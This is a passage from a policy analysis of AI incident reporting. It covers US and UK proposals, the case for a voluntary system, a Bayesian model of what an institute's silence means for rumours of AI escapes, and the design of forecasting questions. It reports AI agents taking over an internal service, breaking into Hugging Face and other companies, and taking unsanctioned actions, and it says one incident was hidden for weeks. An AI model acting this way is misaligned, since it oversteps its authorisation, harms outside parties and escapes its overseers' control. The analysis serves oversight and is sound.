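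Covino and colleagues want the US government to clarify that its voluntary testing framework applies once a developer starts using a model internally. Officials would then know of more internal-only models and learn something about how companies guard them. They also propose standard procedures for reporting incidents with such models, and want agencies to be better able to "receive, verify, and assess" the reports. This comes closest to what an institute would need, especially the ability to verify reports. They note that no federal rule currently requires companies to report on internal models or incidents.

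The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and authorise up to $20 million a year for it, Transformer reported in the summer. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more authority. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, and Congress could use it to let the centre publish findings about incidents without the developer's consent, which would ease the Trade Secrets Act's limits on disclosure. But the version Transformer described would mostly let CAISI continue its current work with a little more money.

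Two other American proposals rely on private auditors. The Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million for it, and have it license the organisations that audit developers' models. A bipartisan bill from six House members would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by firms that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Reuters.

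Illinois has passed an annual audit requirement for large AI developers, which starts in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer follows the state's rules and its own safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read documents on site and forbid note-taking, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions.

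An auditor with that access could come across an undisclosed escape. But the auditor's job is to check compliance rather than investigate incidents, and a yearly audit would be little use for checking a current rumour. Even an audit requirement is hard to pass. An earlier version of California's law included independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed them in response to opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

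The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one of these proposals aimed directly at loss of control. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. The department would have to decide that such a scenario existed before issuing the order, so a published order could give the public the official confirmation it lacks. But somebody would first have to tell the department about the event, and the order would come from Homeland Security rather than CAISI.

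### The case for keeping the system voluntary

Supporters of the voluntary system fear that developers would share less if the law required disclosure. An engineer can currently mention strange behaviour to an AISI researcher without asking a lawyer whether it counts as an incident. If AISI could use that remark to start an enforcement case, the company might send all its communications with AISI through its legal department and disclose only what the law requires. OpenAI's work with AISI on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 probably went further than a statute would have required.

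Another difficulty is setting the reporting threshold. A high threshold like California's excludes nearly all incidents, while a low one could bring a small institute more reports of odd but mostly harmless agent behavior than it could handle. Britain also has limited leverage over American companies, which could delay releasing a model there or ask Washington for help.

These are serious concerns, but there is little evidence that reporting laws make developers less open. California's duty has applied since January 2026 and the EU's since August 2025. During that time, OpenAI kept giving AISI unreleased models, and Anthropic shared its analysis of Mythos 5. The comparison is imperfect because those laws require reports to other bodies, and developers may have had little to report under them. Still, these cases show that a developer can have legal duties to one government body and cooperate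 voluntarily with another.

A law can also make it less risky for developers to be honest about incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service. In Britain, those investigators look for causes rather than assign blame, and a separate body regulates the airlines. Parliament could similarly require developers to report incidents to AISI and leave any penalties to a separate regulator.

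In OpenAI's July incident, responders discovered around 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If a law had required OpenAI to report such unauthorised takeovers to AISI within 72 hours, AISI would have heard by about 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen around 20 July. Earlier notice might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own leaders didn't yet understand what they had found, but AISI could have asked about the agents' activity while it was still going on.

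## What an institute's statement or silence is worth as evidence

A duty to report incidents to AISI would also change what outsiders could infer from AISI's silence. At present they can infer very little, as a rough calculation shows.

### A simple model

The chance that a real event leads to a confirmation is the product of the four conditions' probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. The probabilities here and below are illustrative. Nobody can estimate them from data, because any count of past events leaves out the ones that stayed secret.

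| Illustrative probability that the institute... | Voluntary system | Compulsory notice and a right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| learns of the event | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| has adequate evidence, if it learns | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| has permission to speak, if it has evidence | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| chooses to speak, if it has permission | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **confirms a real event** | **0.05** | **0.45** |

Under the voluntary system, 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 comes to about 0.05, so the institute confirms about 5% of real events.

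Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 20% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 rumours like it, 200 are true. The institute confirms 10 of those and says nothing about the other 190. It also says nothing about the 800 false ones, assuming it never confirms an event that didn't happen. So of the 990 rumours it says nothing about, 190 are true, or about 19%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

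P(event, given silence) = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.19 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.19

A reader might start with a 20% estimate that a lab lost control of a model. If the institute had a 95% chance of staying silent if this happened and would certainly stay silent if it didn't, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 19%.

With compulsory notice and a right to publish, the institute confirms about 45% of real events, which leaves a 55% chance of silence:

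P(event, given silence) = (0.20 × 0.55) ÷ (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.12

Silence that lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 12% is useful, but it still leaves a real chance that the rumour is true. Silence would halve the 20% estimate only if the institute confirmed about 56% of real events, which requires each step towards confirmation to succeed with a probability of roughly 0.86.

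The two reforms raise the confirmation rate much more together than separately. Compulsory notice alone improves the first two steps and raises the rate from 5% to 13%, while a right to publish alone improves the last two and raises it from 5% to 18%. A law that required an institute to be notified of every escape but left ministers or the White House in charge of its announcements would therefore add little to what the public knows.

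The voluntary column probably overstates how often CAISI would confirm an event, because the administration told it to pause its public reports. If its chance of getting permission to publish is 0.05 instead of 0.3, it confirms fewer than 1% of events, and its silence leaves the reader's probability of a loss of control at 20%.

### What the model leaves out

An institute is more likely to learn of a serious escape, because more staff at the company see it and the company may want help, but officials are also more likely to classify it. If severity doubles the chance that the institute learns of the escape to 0.8 and halves the chance that it has permission to speak to 0.15, the product across all the steps is still 5%, so silence is no more reassuring about a serious escape than about a minor one.

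The 5% is also an average across events that developers disclose and events they hide. A developer that promptly tells AISI about an incident may well be planning to tell the public too. Suppose developers disclose half of all events themselves, and the institute confirms 9% of those but only 1% of the hidden ones. The average is still 5%, but the relevant figure for a rumour that the company is trying to keep quiet is 1%, so the institute's silence should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the rumour is true.

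AISI needed a week to publish an account of an incident in its own logs, so a few days of silence about a developer's incident provide almost no evidence. Developers can take far longer to confirm one. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026 during a test that the company Irregular conducted, and Google confirmed this months later, as Willison (2026) noted on his weblog.

AISI and CAISI often fail to confirm an event for the same reason, so their silences are not two independent pieces of evidence. If a developer has told neither of them, CAISI's silence adds nothing to AISI's. Even if they were independent and each confirmed 5% of events, silence from both would lower the reader's 20% estimate only to about 18%.

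The assumption that an institute never confirms a false rumour matters more than it seems to. If an institute wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 false rumours, a confirmation would raise the reader's probability that a rumour is true from 20% to about 93%. If it wrongly confirmed one in 100, a confirmation would raise that probability to only 56%, because true confirmations are so rare that a few false ones would make up much of the total. An institute therefore has good reason to examine records before it speaks, even if that makes it slower.

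A reader's prior estimate that a rumour is true usually matters more than an institute's silence. In 2025, the median forecast of 14 people in Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) was July 2028. OpenAI's agents gained such access about two years before that date. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more safety incidents in September 2026. If that news raised a reader's estimate that the next rumour about OpenAI is true from 20% to 30%, an institute's silence would lower it only to 29%.

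A company that discloses six incidents may be less likely to be hiding a seventh, but Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company had kept quiet about another incident for some time.

### Ranking what an institute might say

From strongest to weakest, the statements an institute might make are:

1. **A report from its own logs.** AISI's account of its July incident is the only example involving a loss of control. Even there, the claims vary in strength. AISI stated as fact that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, but wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" AISI had seen no real-world harm result. The first claim is a confirmation, and the second is a careful version of "we are not aware".
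2. **An endorsement of a developer's account.** This is worth a lot if the institute checked the account against records, and little if it only read the company's blog post. Companies rarely invent embarrassing failures, so an endorsement adds more about the cause or the extent of an event than about whether it happened. Merely mentioning an account isn't an endorsement. In August, AISI referred to "recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic", which left the responsibility for those reports with the companies.
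3. **"We are aware."** An official who is aware of an incident has acknowledged it. An official who is aware of reports of an incident may only have read the news.
4. **"We are not aware."** The value of this answer depends on how likely the institute was to hear of an event.
5. **No comment.** The FBI declined to comment, as Combs reported, even after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

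"We are not aware" is weak evidence that the event didn't happen, but it is stronger than silence. Suppose officials answer honestly, and always give this answer when they know of nothing. If the event happened, there is a 0.6 chance that the institute never learned of it and gives this answer. If it didn't happen, the institute is certain to give it. The answer then lowers the reader's estimate that the event happened from 20% to 13%, compared with 19% after silence. The difference arises because giving this answer doesn't depend on evidence or permission. If compulsory notice raised the institute's chance of learning of the event to 0.9, the same answer would lower the estimate to about 2%.

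A journalist should therefore ask a direct question rather than wait for an announcement. This works only if the institute is willing to answer and the developer itself knows about the event, and in mid-July OpenAI did not know.

A refusal to comment can be slight evidence for a rumour. If officials always refuse when they know something and refuse 80% of the time when they don't, the reader's estimate that the rumour is true should rise from 20% to about 22%. If they refuse every time, it should stay at 20%.

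### Forecasting questions that rely on official sources

People who bet on or forecast AI incidents need a resolution source, a body or publication whose statement settles the question. A government body seems a natural choice because it appears neutral and its statements are easy to cite.

On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, the market *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires "an official report from a national government, regulator, law-enforcement or security agency", a report from an international organisation, or major news coverage of such bodies' findings. One of these bodies, or news coverage citing one, must also describe the event as a serious breach.

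Both July incidents would probably fail to meet the market's criteria. AISI published an official report and called its incident serious, but its agents' worst attempts failed, and their main target was an open-source project rather than the kind of high-risk system the market covers, such as a power grid. OpenAI's agents got into another company's servers, but those servers probably don't meet the market's definition of a high-risk system either, and there is no known official report of findings on the break-in.

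The research organisation RAND accepted a wider range of sources in a forecasting question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required attribution through "a formal assessment with reasonable confidence". That assessment could come from a G20 government or agency, a major security firm or a technology company's security division, so a gag order on one agency couldn't have determined the result. The question resolved as "no" on 1 July 2026, when the final forecast stood at 4%.

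Other questions don't depend on governments at all:

- A market on stolen model weights, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce*, resolves on a disclosure by the developer.
- A market on losses above $100 million, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, relies on incident databases, court documents, company filings and news reports.
- Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* also lets its creator use private knowledge, but only if "I'm legally allowed to use that information to resolve this market".

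The last of these markets has the permission problem in its rules. An official running such a market could know that a lab had lost control of a model but be unable to resolve the market.

Incident databases mostly repeat other people's reports. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the Hugging Face attack to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement and more than a week after the attack itself. The OECD also warns readers not to treat these entries as its official view. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* dates the start of AISI's incident to 26 July, a day later than AISI does. Small date errors like these could change the answer to a question with a tight deadline.

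Waiting for an official statement is also risky, because one may never come. Metaculus, another forecasting site, ran the question *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI* (Barnett, 2023). It resolved as ambiguous at the start of 2025, presumably because the government never published a usable figure.

### A draft question, tested on July 2026

A sound question about the institutes could read: "By 30 November 2026, will AISI or CAISI confirm that an AI system acted outside its operators' limits during July 2026?" It would resolve as "yes" if an institute published a statement that met four conditions:

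- It appears under the institute's own name by the deadline. A renamed or successor body counts.
- It states as fact that an AI system went beyond what its operators had authorised, and that they failed for a time to prevent or stop it.
- It identifies who operated the system and roughly when the event happened.
- It makes clear that the institute examined logs, transcripts or similar records itself.

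The statement doesn't need to contain the phrase "loss of control", because people use it inconsistently. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the OpenAI case as the first real-world example of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses AISI's incident under a framework for loss-of-control risk, although AISI only called the behaviour "unsanctioned".

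Forecasters should answer the question twice, once for systems that an institute operated and once for systems that a developer operated. The July events show why:

| Condition | AISI's incident | OpenAI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Happened in July 2026 | Yes, 25 to 28 July | Yes, with the break-in from 11 to 13 July |
| Institute's own statement by the deadline | Yes, on 4 August | Only mentions in reports on other subjects |
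| Acted outside its operators' limits | Yes, by AISI's own description | Yes, by OpenAI's description |
| Institute examined the records | Yes | No sign of it |
| **Resolution** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the question had not separated the two kinds of operator, it would have resolved as "yes" on 4 August because of AISI's own test. Someone who saw only the result might then have concluded that a government institute had confirmed a loss of control at an AI lab, which neither institute had done.

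The fourth condition matters just as much. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI treated the summer's incidents as established facts. If the question accepted any official statement that an event had happened, a lenient judge could have resolved the OpenAI case as "yes" based on that report, without AISI having learned anything new about OpenAI's systems.

The date a forecasting question resolves also depends on whose statement counts as evidence. If the victim's statement were enough, a question could have resolved on 16 July, with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A question about OpenAI's models would have resolved on 21 July if the developer's statement were enough.

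### What a "no" means

The OpenAI half of the draft question resolves as "no" even though OpenAI, Hugging Face and the invited investigators all agree that the attack happened. That "no" would mislead nobody, because the other evidence is public. With a rumour about an internal event, the "no" might be the only evidence people have, and they couldn't tell why the institute had said nothing.

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance and expects an institute to confirm 5% of such events should give a confirmation only a 1% chance. A reader may take that 1% as strong doubt about the event, when it mostly reflects doubt that an institute would confirm it.

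Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* asks whether it will be confirmed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also stole model weights from OpenAI. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. If they expected half of real thefts to be confirmed, that 7% would imply a 14% chance that the agents stole some weights. If they were relying only on an institute that confirmed 5% of events, they couldn't justify a forecast above 5%, even if they were certain of the theft. They were probably counting on OpenAI or someone else to confirm it.

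Forecasting questions that depend on a report have the same weakness. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) resolved as "no" when its deadline passed at the end of that year. The result shows that no qualifying report had appeared by then. It can't establish that no AI system had gained such access, although that may well be true.

Writers of such questions can reduce the problem by accepting several sources and setting a later deadline for the evidence than for the event. If the event must happen by December but evidence is accepted for another year, a case like Google's, where the confirmation came months later, can still count.

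*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposed a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement on questions with no good source. The council could weigh leaks, a victim's logs and a company's evasive answers without waiting for a minister's approval. But it would have no special access to a developer's records, so its members might have to give a probability instead of a yes or no when assessing a rumour about an internal-only model.
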